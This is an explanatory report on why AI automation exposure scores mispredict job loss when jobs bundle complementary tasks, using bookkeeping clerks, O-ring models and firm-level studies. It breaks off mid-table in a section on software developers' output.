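# Why task-level automation exposure scores mispredict job loss when roles bundle tasks

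## The inference from an exposure score to job loss

An exposure score is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. Economists usually calculate it by listing the occupation's tasks, rating each for whether the technology could do it or speed it up, and averaging the ratings. According to *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use such scores to describe which workers artificial intelligence may affect.

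The most widely cited figures come from a 2023 paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They estimated that 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and that about 19% had at least half exposed. The people who compute such scores reject the inference that an occupation scoring 60% will lose about 60% of its jobs. Mouchel and colleagues write that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a wage forecast, and Eloundou and colleagues doubted whether occupations break down entirely into tasks. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that these warnings tend to be left out when the scores are used in policy work. The economist Alex Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* that people hear a job is 80% exposed and picture 80% of it disappearing.

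The simple reading can fail in both directions. An occupation with a high score can grow, and one with a low score can collapse.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks keep organisations' financial records. They held 1,532,400 jobs in the United States in 2025, at a median wage of $50,670, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. This section uses their work as an example to define its terms.

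A task is a unit of work that an employer could in principle assign to a person or a machine, such as reconciling a bank statement with the firm's own records. A job, or role, is the set of tasks that one worker does for an employer or in self-employment, a definition that the EU training agency Cedefop takes from the International Labour Organization. This report calls that set a bundle. An occupation is a statistical category that groups similar jobs, but bundles differ a good deal within a single occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes full-charge bookkeepers, who maintain an organisation's entire books, from accounting clerks, who typically work for larger companies and may handle only the bills the company owes, but both have the same occupational score.

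The task lists behind most US exposure scores come from the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET has 1,016 occupational titles and detailed data on 923 of them. The current release, version 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements. Much of the information comes from surveys that sample workplaces and then workers within them.

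O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks, including reconciling records of bank transactions, preparing payroll, answering telephones, operating typewriters, and complying with federal, state and company rules. The last is hardly a separate task, since a clerk complies with the rules while doing everything else. Nor does every clerk do every task. O\*NET's *Task Statements* defines a "core" task as one with at least 67% relevance and an average importance rating of at least 3, so a core task can be missing from about a third of the jobs in the occupation.

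Automation means that a machine does a task that a worker used to do, as when software matches each bank transaction to an invoice and the clerk no longer checks. Augmentation means that the worker still does the task, but faster or better with the machine's help, as when software drafts the monthly report and the clerk corrects it. Displacement is the fall in demand for workers in an occupation that results from automation. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) shows that augmentation can also harm workers, because a technology that makes them more productive at some of their current tasks can lower their real wages, especially when demand for those tasks barely responds to price.

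Eloundou and colleagues define a task as exposed if access to the AI system would cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. Ignoring the partial credit that some scores give, a clerk's occupation is 60% exposed if 60% of its tasks meet that definition or, in scores that weight by time, if the tasks that meet it take up 60% of the working week. In a 40-hour week, that is 24 hours. If the software halves the time on every exposed task, the clerk saves 12 hours, or 30% of the week. If the software does those tasks unattended, the clerk saves all 24. The score is 60% in both cases because the definition covers both automation and augmentation.

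### The Karpathy dashboard

In March 2026, readers were quick to infer job loss from a chart of exposure scores. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, had posted *US Job Market Visualizer*, an interactive chart that covers 342 occupations and 143 million jobs, with a rectangle for each occupation sized by employment. One colour setting shows "Digital AI Exposure" on a scale from 0 to 10. A language model produced the scores by rating the Bureau of Labor Statistics' description of each occupation according to a written prompt. The prompt's main cue was whether the work is digital, and a job that someone could do entirely from a home office was to score 7 or higher. Software developers got a 9 and roofers a 1. *Which Jobs are at Risk From AI*, from the Indian think tank CSEP, reports that occupations with 34.3% of US employment scored 7 or more.

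In Karpathy's data, occupations paying over $100,000 had an average exposure score of 6.7, against 3.4 for those paying under $35,000. His chart spread fast, and many people who shared it predicted doom for white-collar workers (Ma, 2026, *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis of the U.S. labor market*). Within a day or so he took the data down, saying it was a two-hour Saturday project that people had "wildly misinterpreted."

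Karpathy had put a warning on the site: "A high score does not predict the job will disappear." It gives the example of software developers, since demand for software could grow as each developer produces more. Few people passed the warning on. The prompt also contributed to the misreading, because it told the model to count as exposure the possibility that AI would make each worker so productive that employers would need fewer of them. The score therefore included part of a forecast of job loss but left out how much more the public would buy. The model also scored each occupation as a whole rather than task by task, so the 9 was not a share of anything, and readers who took 9 out of 10 to mean nine jobs in ten had even less basis for doing so than with the 2023 scores.

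Professionals make the same mistake. In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, Autor and Thompson (2026) tell students that economists habitually equate exposure with job loss. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, had made the complaint more bluntly in a talk at Stanford the year before, saying "Exposure is not a very useful term," according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025). He objects that the word covers occupations in which automation has had opposite effects, as two of his own cases show.

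### What "job loss" can mean

Software took over part of the work of both taxi drivers and proofreaders. According to Autor and Thompson, US employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by 249% between 1980 and 2018, while their hourly wages rose by 16%, slightly less than the 20% rise in other occupations. Over the same period, the number of proofreaders fell by 60%, and the wages of those who remained rose by 44%. Whether automation was bad for proofreaders depends on whether one measures employment or wages.

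"Job loss" runs together at least four outcomes:

- Layoffs: employers dismiss people who now hold the job.
- Fewer hires: employers keep their staff but stop replacing those who leave, or stop taking on beginners.
- A smaller occupation: fewer people do the work in total, however that came about.
- Lower pay: the jobs survive and are worth less.

The first three can differ widely, as the clerks show. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of clerks will fall by 85,600, or 6%, between 2025 and 2035. It also projects about 144,100 openings a year over that decade, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. Employers could make the whole reduction without layoffs by leaving roughly 6% of vacated posts unfilled. The people who would have filled those posts would lose out, but counts of dismissals would not include them.

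Something like this may already be happening with AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. It did find suggestive evidence that employers in exposed occupations had slowed their hiring of younger workers, which unemployment data alone would not have shown.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age, gender, race and birthplace, from 1980 to 2016. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation had a 12% fall in relative wages and an 8.2% fall in hours worked per person. Losing tasks therefore does hurt workers on average, which is evidence against dismissing exposure scores as pure noise. But the study measured tasks that machines had actually taken from workers during those 36 years, and much of the harm was lower wages, which a forecast of headcount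 alone would have missed.

### The six premises

On a simple reading, an exposure score is the share of an occupation's jobs that will disappear. To predict 60% fewer bookkeeping clerks from a hypothetical score of 60%, a forecaster has to assume all of the following.

1. The score measures how much of the job a machine can do. At 60%, that is 24 hours of a clerk's 40-hour week.
2. Employers hand those tasks over, and the human time disappears. They buy the software, it works in their firm, and nobody spends the saved hours checking its output.
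3. The remaining tasks are unaffected. A clerk who no longer enters invoices answers questions about accounts no better and no faster than before.
4. The exposed tasks can be taken out, and the job otherwise stays as it was. The firm can lift invoice entry away from the clerk who also chases the late payers, and can pool what is left into full-time posts.
5. It does not matter which tasks go. Copying figures from one ledger to another counts the same as working out why two sets of records disagree.
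6. The amount of output sold stays the same. Cheaper bookkeeping brings in no new clients, and no existing client asks for more of it.

If all six assumptions hold, software would take over 240 of the 400 hours that ten clerks work each week, and four clerks could cover the remaining 160. By the same calculation, the whole occupation would lose about 919,000 of its 1,532,400 jobs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects less than a tenth of that loss, though it too expects automation to shrink the occupation. It holds the amount of work fixed and concludes that fewer employees can do it, which is premises 2 and 6. But it also expects the remaining clerks to move from entering data towards analysing their clients' books and advising them, which contradicts premise 4. The bureau's number is also a forecast, and it may underestimate the loss. The previous round of projections, which O\*NET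 OnLine still shows, put the occupation at 1,613,400 jobs in 2024. The 2025 figure is 81,000 lower, a one-year drop almost as large as the one the bureau now expects over ten years. Revisions between rounds may explain part of the gap.

When a premise fails, the actual job loss can be smaller or larger than the score suggests. If small firms never install the software, premise 2 fails and more clerks keep their jobs. If lower prices bring in clients who used to do without a bookkeeper, premise 6 fails and the occupation may even grow. If premise 4 fails, the loss can be larger. A builder who employs one clerk may decide that the remaining 16 hours of work don't justify a job, take over that work, and let the clerk go, in which case the firm loses 100% of its clerk jobs despite a score of 60%.

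None of the six is absurd, and for some occupations most have held. The following sections test them in this order, starting with what the score measures.

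## How exposure scores are built and what they count

Most exposure scores for language models use the method in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) or start from its published ratings. Premise 1 is that the score measures how much of the job a machine can do. Whether that holds depends on how the ratings were produced and weighted in the average.

O\*NET listed 19,265 tasks at the time. To rate a task, the rater imagined a worker of average expertise with access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. That model could work from about 2,000 words of text and had no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. The rater then chose a label:

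- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time for the task without loss of quality.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, would cut the time by at least half.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone would not, but software built on top of it could.

Eloundou and colleagues labeled tasks that need image tools separately but counted them as E2 in the analysis. They treat quality as equal if the recipient of the output would not notice or care that a model had helped. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and set it high partly because they guessed that real savings would fall short of their estimates.

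Humans and GPT-4 rated separately and chose the same label about 66% of the time. The human raters were the authors, plus contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI.

In the average, tasks that O\*NET marks as core count double and supplemental ones count once. If E1 and E2 stand for the weighted shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels, the three resulting scores are:

α = E1

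β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Eloundou and colleagues treat α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound, and they use β for most of their results. In β, they give E2 tasks half credit because those tasks need extra investment before anyone saves time on them.

### One clerk's score by hand

Take a bookkeeping clerk with only five tasks. The labels below are one plausible reading of the rubric, and the hours are made up.

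| Task | Weight | Label | Credit in β | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a monthly summary of the accounts for the owner | 2 (core) | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reconcile the bank statement with the firm's records | 2 (core) | E2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Prepare the payroll | 2 (core) | E2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Visit late payers and settle disputes | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 | 22 |
| Take cash and cheques to the bank | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | 0 | 4 |

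The weights add up to 9. Only the summary is E1, and its weight is 2, so α is 2/9, or 22%. The two E2 tasks have a combined weight of 4. Adding them at full credit gives a ζ of 6/9, or 67%, and adding them at half credit gives a β of 4/9, or 44%. Weighting the tasks by the clerk's hours instead lowers β to 20%, because the 22 hours spent with late payers get no credit.

None of these figures can be converted into working time. The clerk could save as little as one hour a week, by using the model only to write the summary in half the time, or as much as 14, if machines do all three exposed tasks unattended. Under premise 1, a score of 44% means about 18 hours of machine work a week, which is more than the clerk spends on those three tasks.

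### The half credit

The estimates depend most on the weight given to E2. In the human ratings, 3% of US workers have over half their tasks exposed when only E1 counts, and the share rises to 49% when E2 counts in full. The widely quoted 19% comes from the β version, which gives E2 half weight.

Mouchel and colleagues measured the same dependence in numbers of workers. Using the 2023 GPT-4 ratings, they counted the US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit for E2 tasks, 36.2 million with the usual half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle the choice of weight, because it concerns how much an unbuilt tool should count today. But part of it can be settled by checking whether the software that raters imagined in 2023 now exists.

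The rubric set a low bar for E2. Raters were to use the label where it was "easy to imagine" software that would do the job. One worked example, an allergist prescribing medication, gets an E2 although the explanation adds that a human must still make the final decision. Another, negotiating contracts, also gets an E2, with the remark that many people would first have to accept new tools. In both examples the label records a possible saving, and the explanation gives a reason the saving might not happen. The average uses only the labels, so it leaves out those reasons.

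### Unweighted, unlisted and outdated tasks

An exposure score that ignores task importance counts a barber's record-keeping as much as cutting hair. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that barbers had reasonably high exposure and attributed it to this lack of weighting. They also tried O\*NET's importance ratings as weights and found that their overall results hardly changed. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, got a similar result when they rebuilt an older score with and without importance weights. The two versions had a correlation of 0.986 across occupations. Weighting therefore makes little difference to a ranking of the whole economy, but it can greatly change the score of a single occupation, as with the clerk whose score fell from 44% to 20%.

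A task's importance is also a poor measure of the time it takes. O\*NET asks workers how often they do a task but does not record hours. Mouchel and colleagues estimate time shares from those frequency answers, while economists at Anthropic asked Claude to guess how long each task takes.

Task lists leave out some work. Eloundou and colleagues warn that the lists may omit skills a job tacitly requires, and that some tasks depend on earlier ones. They add that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if task lists describe poorly how people work. Because task scores are averaged, leaving a task out has the same effect as giving it the average score of the remaining tasks. That probably overstates exposure for a clerk who relies on unlisted knowledge, such as which supplier always sends a wrong invoice in March.

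Exposure scores can also be too low. "Edit written materials or documents" is an O\*NET activity in occupations that employ only 2.4% of US workers, yet OpenAI classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under it. Most people who edit do it as part of another task, such as writing a report, and their task lists include only the report. A rater who sees only "prepare reports" may miss the editing, where a chatbot helps most.

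Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters did not come from a wide range of occupations and mostly did not know which occupation a work activity belonged to. O\*NET lists both the gambling cage worker who cashes cheques at a window and the online merchant who emails receipts under "Execute sales or other financial transactions", and one label cannot suit both. The International Labour Organization (ILO) asked workers instead. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), 1,640 workers judged the automation potential of 2,861 tasks from a Polish list of 29,753. Experts reviewed their answers, and a model trained on them then rated the remaining tasks. Workers know the job better than AI specialists do, but they may know less about what the software can do.

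The 2023 ratings are also old, yet policy work still relies on them, as Lund and colleagues found. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) calls exposure scores "frontier-dependent measurements whose validity decays rapidly". Updating the ratings did not raise every score, even though systems in 2026 can browse the web and work inside office software. Mouchel and colleagues re-rated the O\*NET tasks with seven newer models, a rubric that assumes such a system, and news and research passages about what AI can do. Most of the seven gave the E1 label to more tasks than GPT-4 had in 2023. They gave E2 and the image label to far fewer, between 12% and 24% of tasks compared with 41% in 2023.

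Scores for single occupations changed a lot. Under the index that was also fitted to data on Claude use, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. Nobody has checked the new labels against the judgement of people who do these jobs, and the models that produced them are much smaller than the systems they were rating, which may have made their ratings cautious. The 0.21 for court reporters may therefore not be the true figure, but anyone who planned a career around the 0.96 relied on a score that fell by more than three quarters under a different rubric three years later.

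### Whole occupations and individual jobs

The best-known automation forecast before language models scored whole occupations rather than tasks. *The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, appeared as a working paper in 2013 and in a journal in 2017. With a group of machine learning experts, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O\*NET measures of things that machines did badly, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Occupations with a probability above 70% held 47% of US employment.

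That number was the share of people working in occupations that a model classed as high-risk over an unspecified "decade or two", though it was widely reported as the share of jobs that computers would take. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs* that labelling a whole occupation automatable or not ignores how much tasks vary within it. They add that creative skill, one of the supposed obstacles to automation, may matter less now that machines generate text and images.

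In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn tested how much estimates change when risk is assigned to individual workers instead of whole occupations. They used an OECD survey of adult skills in which workers report what they do in their jobs, such as how often they advise people or give presentations. Starting from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they estimated how risk varied with the tasks workers reported, then predicted each worker's risk from that worker's own tasks. The share of US jobs in the survey with a risk above 70% was 38% when everyone in an occupation received the same risk and 9% when each worker received an individual one.

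Both calculations assume the same technology, so the drop comes from how jobs bundle tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, and an occupation-level calculation applies that figure to every clerk. But in an earlier paper for the OECD, Arntz and her co-authors found that only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The 98% figure did not account for these tasks in the jobs of the other 76%. Clerks with the same job title can therefore face quite different risks, which an occupational average does not capture.

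The 9% estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on the same 70 hand-assigned labels, so any mistakes Frey and Osborne made about the technology carry over. Regression pulls predictions towards the middle, so fewer workers score above the 70% threshold, regardless of their tasks. The method also assumes that a hard-to-automate task protects the job that contains it, so the estimate is too low where employers can give that task to someone else.

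### Abilities, patents and chat logs

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) rated abilities instead of tasks. They asked 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, whether each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition or translation, could be used for each of 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension or inductive reasoning. An occupation's score depends on how much it needs the abilities that respondents linked to AI. The scores average zero and run from −2.67 to 1.53, so they can't be read as shares of tasks.

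Michael Webb (2020) extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose, disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. The method is easy to inspect and captures what inventors have already tried to build. But inventors patent machinery and scientific instruments more readily than new uses for a chatbot, which biases the scores towards physical and technical work.

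More recent scores start from what people do with AI. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory matched O\*NET tasks to conversations with Claude and to requests that companies' software sends it. A task scores zero unless the data include at least 100 observations of its use for work and its 2023 β rating is at least 0.5. A task that meets both conditions scores 0.5 plus half the share of its use that is automation. Suppose payroll meets the β condition, and Claude users bring it 1,000 times and hand the work over entirely in 40% of cases. Payroll then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. With only 90 uses, it would score zero. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the estimated time spent on each. The mean across occupations is 0.08, compared with 0.32 for a 2023 score by Eloundou and colleagues of how far a language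 model could automate each occupation.

Observed use is better evidence that people find a tool helpful for a task than a rater's guess is. But it reflects one company's customers and misses what lawyers or doctors do with specialised products. The second test also carries the 2023 ratings into the new score, because a task rated E0 then still scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it.

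### How far the scores disagree

Steele and Cruz compared six of these measures and a seventh of their own. The two highest-scoring occupations are telephone operators and telemarketers in the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, genetic counsellors and financial examiners in Felten's, and wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians in Webb's. Mechanical drafters and morticians score highest in a 2018 measure by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which rates how suitable work activities are for machine learning. Frey and Osborne's probabilities fall as pay rises, while Felten's scores rise steeply with it. A government that wanted to retrain the most exposed workers would start with low-paid workers if it used Frey and Osborne's measure, and with lawyers and teachers if it used Felten's.

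Some of this spread is reasonable because the researchers asked different questions in different years, but it is harder to excuse when the question is the same. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three leading AI models the same tasks and the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between raters was as low as 57%. Changing the rater changed the sign of one of their estimated effects on employment. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, by one of the same economists, reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% across four models.

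Comparisons with actual use are also mixed. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports little correlation between Claude use and exposure scores, but Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 ratings and Massenkoff and McCrory's occupational scores. The second correlation is partly built in, because a task with a low 2023 rating cannot score at all in Massenkoff and McCrory's Anthropic measure.

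### The BLS categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) responded to the variety of exposure scores by combining five of them into one. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* rate each of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. Three of the five scores are theoretical: Felten's, the one by Eloundou and colleagues, and another that applies their framework with an older OpenAI model as the rater. The other two are based on observed AI use, with data from Anthropic and from Microsoft's Copilot.

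For each source, BLS replaced an occupation's score with its percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score, so that it could compare scores on different scales, such as −2.67 to 1.53 and 0 to 0.73. It then took the median rank across the three theoretical sources and the median across the two observed ones. A clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar values, used these two medians to sort the occupations into the four categories. Where a source did not cover an occupation, BLS estimated the missing rank from the other sources and the broad occupational group, which it did 211 times across 75 occupations.

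Ranks remove some of the false precision, since readers can't mistake "very high" for 60% of jobs. They also remove information, because each occupation would keep its rank and category if AI became twice as capable at everything. BLS warns that the categories are relative and imply no absolute level of exposure.

Three of the five sources also depend on the same 2023 definition of exposure. Two of the three theoretical scores share one rubric, and Anthropic's measure uses ratings from that rubric as a filter. Agreement among the five sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be.

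BLS notes that its categories do not forecast employment or wages, estimate the chance that employers will adopt AI, or separate automation from augmentation. The theoretical sources are based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and the observed ones may overrepresent early adopters. BLS also says that all five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, abilities or activities, so they do not account for bottlenecks or for tasks that make each other more valuable.

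### From possible use to actual use

Premise 2 holds only if employers automate the exposed tasks and people no longer spend time on them. An exposure score measures neither. The best evidence on whether employers automate the tasks comes from a survey reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Because no survey can ask each person about thousands of tasks, Bick and his co-authors first asked workers for their detailed occupation, then used O\*NET to find its ten most important activities. Respondents marked the activities they did regularly and, among those, the ones for which they had used generative AI. Each task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI to help. The survey is nationally representative, and the task questions ran in four waves between August 2025 and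 May 2026. Adoption rates varied widely across tasks, but their ranking stayed stable from wave to wave, which suggests that respondents were not answering at random.

One study compared adoption with four exposure scores, by Eloundou and colleagues, Felten, Webb and Brynjolfsson. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks.

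Clerical and administrative workers tend to use AI less than their exposure scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that some have modest technical skills and that compliance and data privacy rules stop others. The scores don't account for these rules, so a clerk who isn't allowed to paste the payroll into a chatbot has the same score as one who is. Workers with a lot of autonomy use AI more than their scores predict, perhaps because they don't need anyone's approval and they gain from producing more.

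Generative AI has spread to many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Even workers who do the same task in the same occupation differ in whether they use AI for it, and a score for the occupation or task can't account for that difference.

The survey also casts doubt on scores based on chat logs. Bick and colleagues compared their adoption rates with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. A classifier that sees the conversation but not the user's occupation tends to label it as a generic activity, such as editing. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of AI use in the chat data, depending on the company, but only 22% in the survey.

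Low adoption is only weak evidence that the clerks' jobs are safe. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* argues that observed use can severely understate what AI can do where organisations are slow to adopt it. A firm that bans chatbots this year, for example, may buy an approved product next year. Forecasts of job loss would therefore be too optimistic if they treated the gap between exposure and use as permanent, and premature if they ignored it.

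Bick and colleagues asked whether AI helped with a task, not whether the worker's hours on it fell, so a clerk who drafts a letter with a chatbot and then spends the time saved correcting it counts as an adopter. Testing the second half of premise 2, that the human time disappears, requires other evidence, as does finding out what workers do with any hours they save.

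## Complementary tasks and the value of the work that remains

Premise 3 is that automating some tasks does not change how well the clerk does the rest or how much they are worth to the firm. Any exposure score that averages task ratings makes the same assumption. If a clerk has four equally weighted tasks, automating invoice entry adds 25 percentage points to the score whether or not software already runs the payroll. Economists call tasks separable when each one counts independently of the others.

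In many jobs, tasks are complementary, so doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. Imas gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. A bookkeeper's tasks also depend on each other, since a perfectly reconciled bank account is of little use to an owner whose payroll is wrong.

### The O-ring model

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a simple model of complementary tasks, named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the qualities of the steps in production multiply instead of adding up. If a product takes ten steps and workers do each one at 99% of perfect quality, output is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90% of its maximum. At 95% per step, output is about 60% of the maximum, a third lower. If any step has zero quality, output is zero.

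In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to the tasks of one worker. The worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a constant, a, times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the n qualities. If all tasks are equally demanding, the best split is even, so each task gets h/n hours and has quality q = a × h/n, and output is qⁿ.

The firm then automates k of the tasks with machines of quality θ. The worker now divides the same h hours among only n − k tasks, and the quality of each rises to q × n/(n − k). Dividing the new output by the old gives:

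new output ÷ old output = (θ/q)^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)

The first factor is the gain or loss from using machines instead of the worker for k tasks. The second is the improvement in the remaining tasks when the worker has more time for them. Gans and Goldfarb call this improvement the focus effect.

Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week, ten on each of four tasks: entering invoices, reconciling the bank account, running the payroll and chasing late payers.

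| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if the machine is as good as the clerk was (θ = q) | Machine quality at which output breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.37 times | 42% of q |
| 2 | 20 | 4 times | 50% of q |
| 3 | 40 | 4 times | 63% of q |

Automating one task raises output as long as the machine's quality is above about 42% of the clerk's. Payroll software half as good as the clerk would still raise output by 19%, because the clerk has a third more time for each of the other three tasks. These figures measure quality-adjusted output in a very stylised model, so they don't imply that a real clerk would become four times as productive.

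The break-even quality rises with each task automated, because the machines' weaknesses multiply. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when that would make the job better and when it would make it smaller. In the formula, a worker with ten tasks who hands over nine has ten times as long for the last one. Output still falls unless the machines reach about 77% of the worker's old quality on the other nine. At 70%, output drops by 60%.

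### Lumpy adoption and higher pay

When tasks are complementary, the value of one machine depends on how many others the firm has, so the firm may adopt several at once instead of deciding on each separately, as it could if the tasks were separable.

Suppose the clerk's original output is worth $1,000 a week, the firm can sell any extra at the same price, and each machine rents for $1,500 a week. If machines are as good as the clerk was, one machine adds $1,370 a week, which is less than its rent, and two add $3,000, which exactly covers theirs. The firm therefore rents no machines while they are slightly worse than the clerk, and two once they are slightly better. Machine quality improves gradually, but the firm automates half the clerk's tasks at once. Anyone extrapolating from its earlier behaviour would have predicted no automation.

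The same multiplication can raise pay. If machines take over three of the clerk's four tasks and do each 10% better, output rises by 33% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1), although the clerk does the fourth task no differently. An hour spent on that task is now worth 33% more to the firm. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022), in *The Remainder Effect*, had reached a similar result from a different model, in which automation displaces workers from some tasks but raises the returns to skill on the rest.

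The worker doesn't necessarily receive the gain. If plenty of other people could do the fourth task, the firm has little reason to pay more for it. Gans adds that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat. The worker may be contributing more, but the firm is also becoming more able to do without that contribution.

### Broad and narrow exposure

If workers move their time to the remaining tasks, two occupations with the same average exposure should fare differently depending on how that exposure is spread across their tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which took over nearly everything an operator did, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The operators had almost no other tasks to move to, whereas the economists can spend the time they save on research.

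Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this idea on US companies between 2014 and 2023, using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements linked to publicly traded firms. They used a language model to extract over a million descriptions of AI uses, such as forecasting fraud in car lending, from the profiles of employees who build AI systems. They then compared the wording of each description with that of O\*NET tasks and counted the closest 5% of pairs as matches. This gave every task in every firm its own exposure figure, so an analyst at JPMorgan Chase could be exposed in different ways from one at Walmart.

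For each occupation in each firm, they calculated two numbers. One is the average exposure of its tasks, much like a conventional score. The other, which they call concentration, is the variance of exposure across the tasks. Consider two jobs with four tasks each. In one, every task has an exposure of 0.4, and in the other, two tasks have 0.8 and two have zero. Both jobs average 0.4, but the variance is zero in the first and 0.16 in the second. In their model, the effect on employment is roughly

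change in employment = −A × average + B × concentration + effect of the firm's growth

where A and B are positive numbers to be estimated. Telemarketers and sales managers, for instance, had similar average exposure to software that automates dealings with customers. The sales managers' exposure was more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so comparing them directly is misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's adoption from the universities it recruited from in 2005–2009 and the share of their graduates who later went into AI work. For example, State Street hired mostly from New England, and BNY Mellon from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one region's universities produced more AI specialists, adopting AI became cheaper for the firm with ties there, for reasons that had little to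 do with its business. They used other firms' activity to predict which tasks were exposed.

In their preferred estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cut an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5% over five years, while an equal increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. On this evidence premise 3 is wrong, but average exposure still predicts losses, and narrow exposure alone doesn't make a job safe.

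The size of the concentration effect is less certain than its direction. Without the university-based prediction, it was only 1.3% to 1.9%, compared with a loss of 5.7% to 8.7% from average exposure. Hampole and colleagues attribute this smaller estimate to measurement error, which is plausible because many firms have only a few AI systems for calculating a variance. They also did not observe how workers spent their time, but inferred it from job advertisements, where skills tied to exposed tasks became less common relative to others.

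Firm growth offset much of the rest. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI adoption increased a firm's total employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years. However, the method compares occupations with other occupations and firms with other firms, so it can't show whether AI raised or lowered employment in the whole economy. The study also leaves out computer occupations, mostly predates generative AI, and uses LinkedIn data, which overrepresent professionals.

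### Writing code and releasing software

Programming allows a more direct look at complementary tasks because developers' work leaves a record at every stage. They write lines of code in files and save sets of changes as commits. They then open a pull request to ask colleagues to review and merge the changes. Eventually the project publishes a new version, called a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately. As a check, they ran the same comparison on two coding tools without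 AI and found very small effects.

| Stage | Output per developer after adopting all three generations, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
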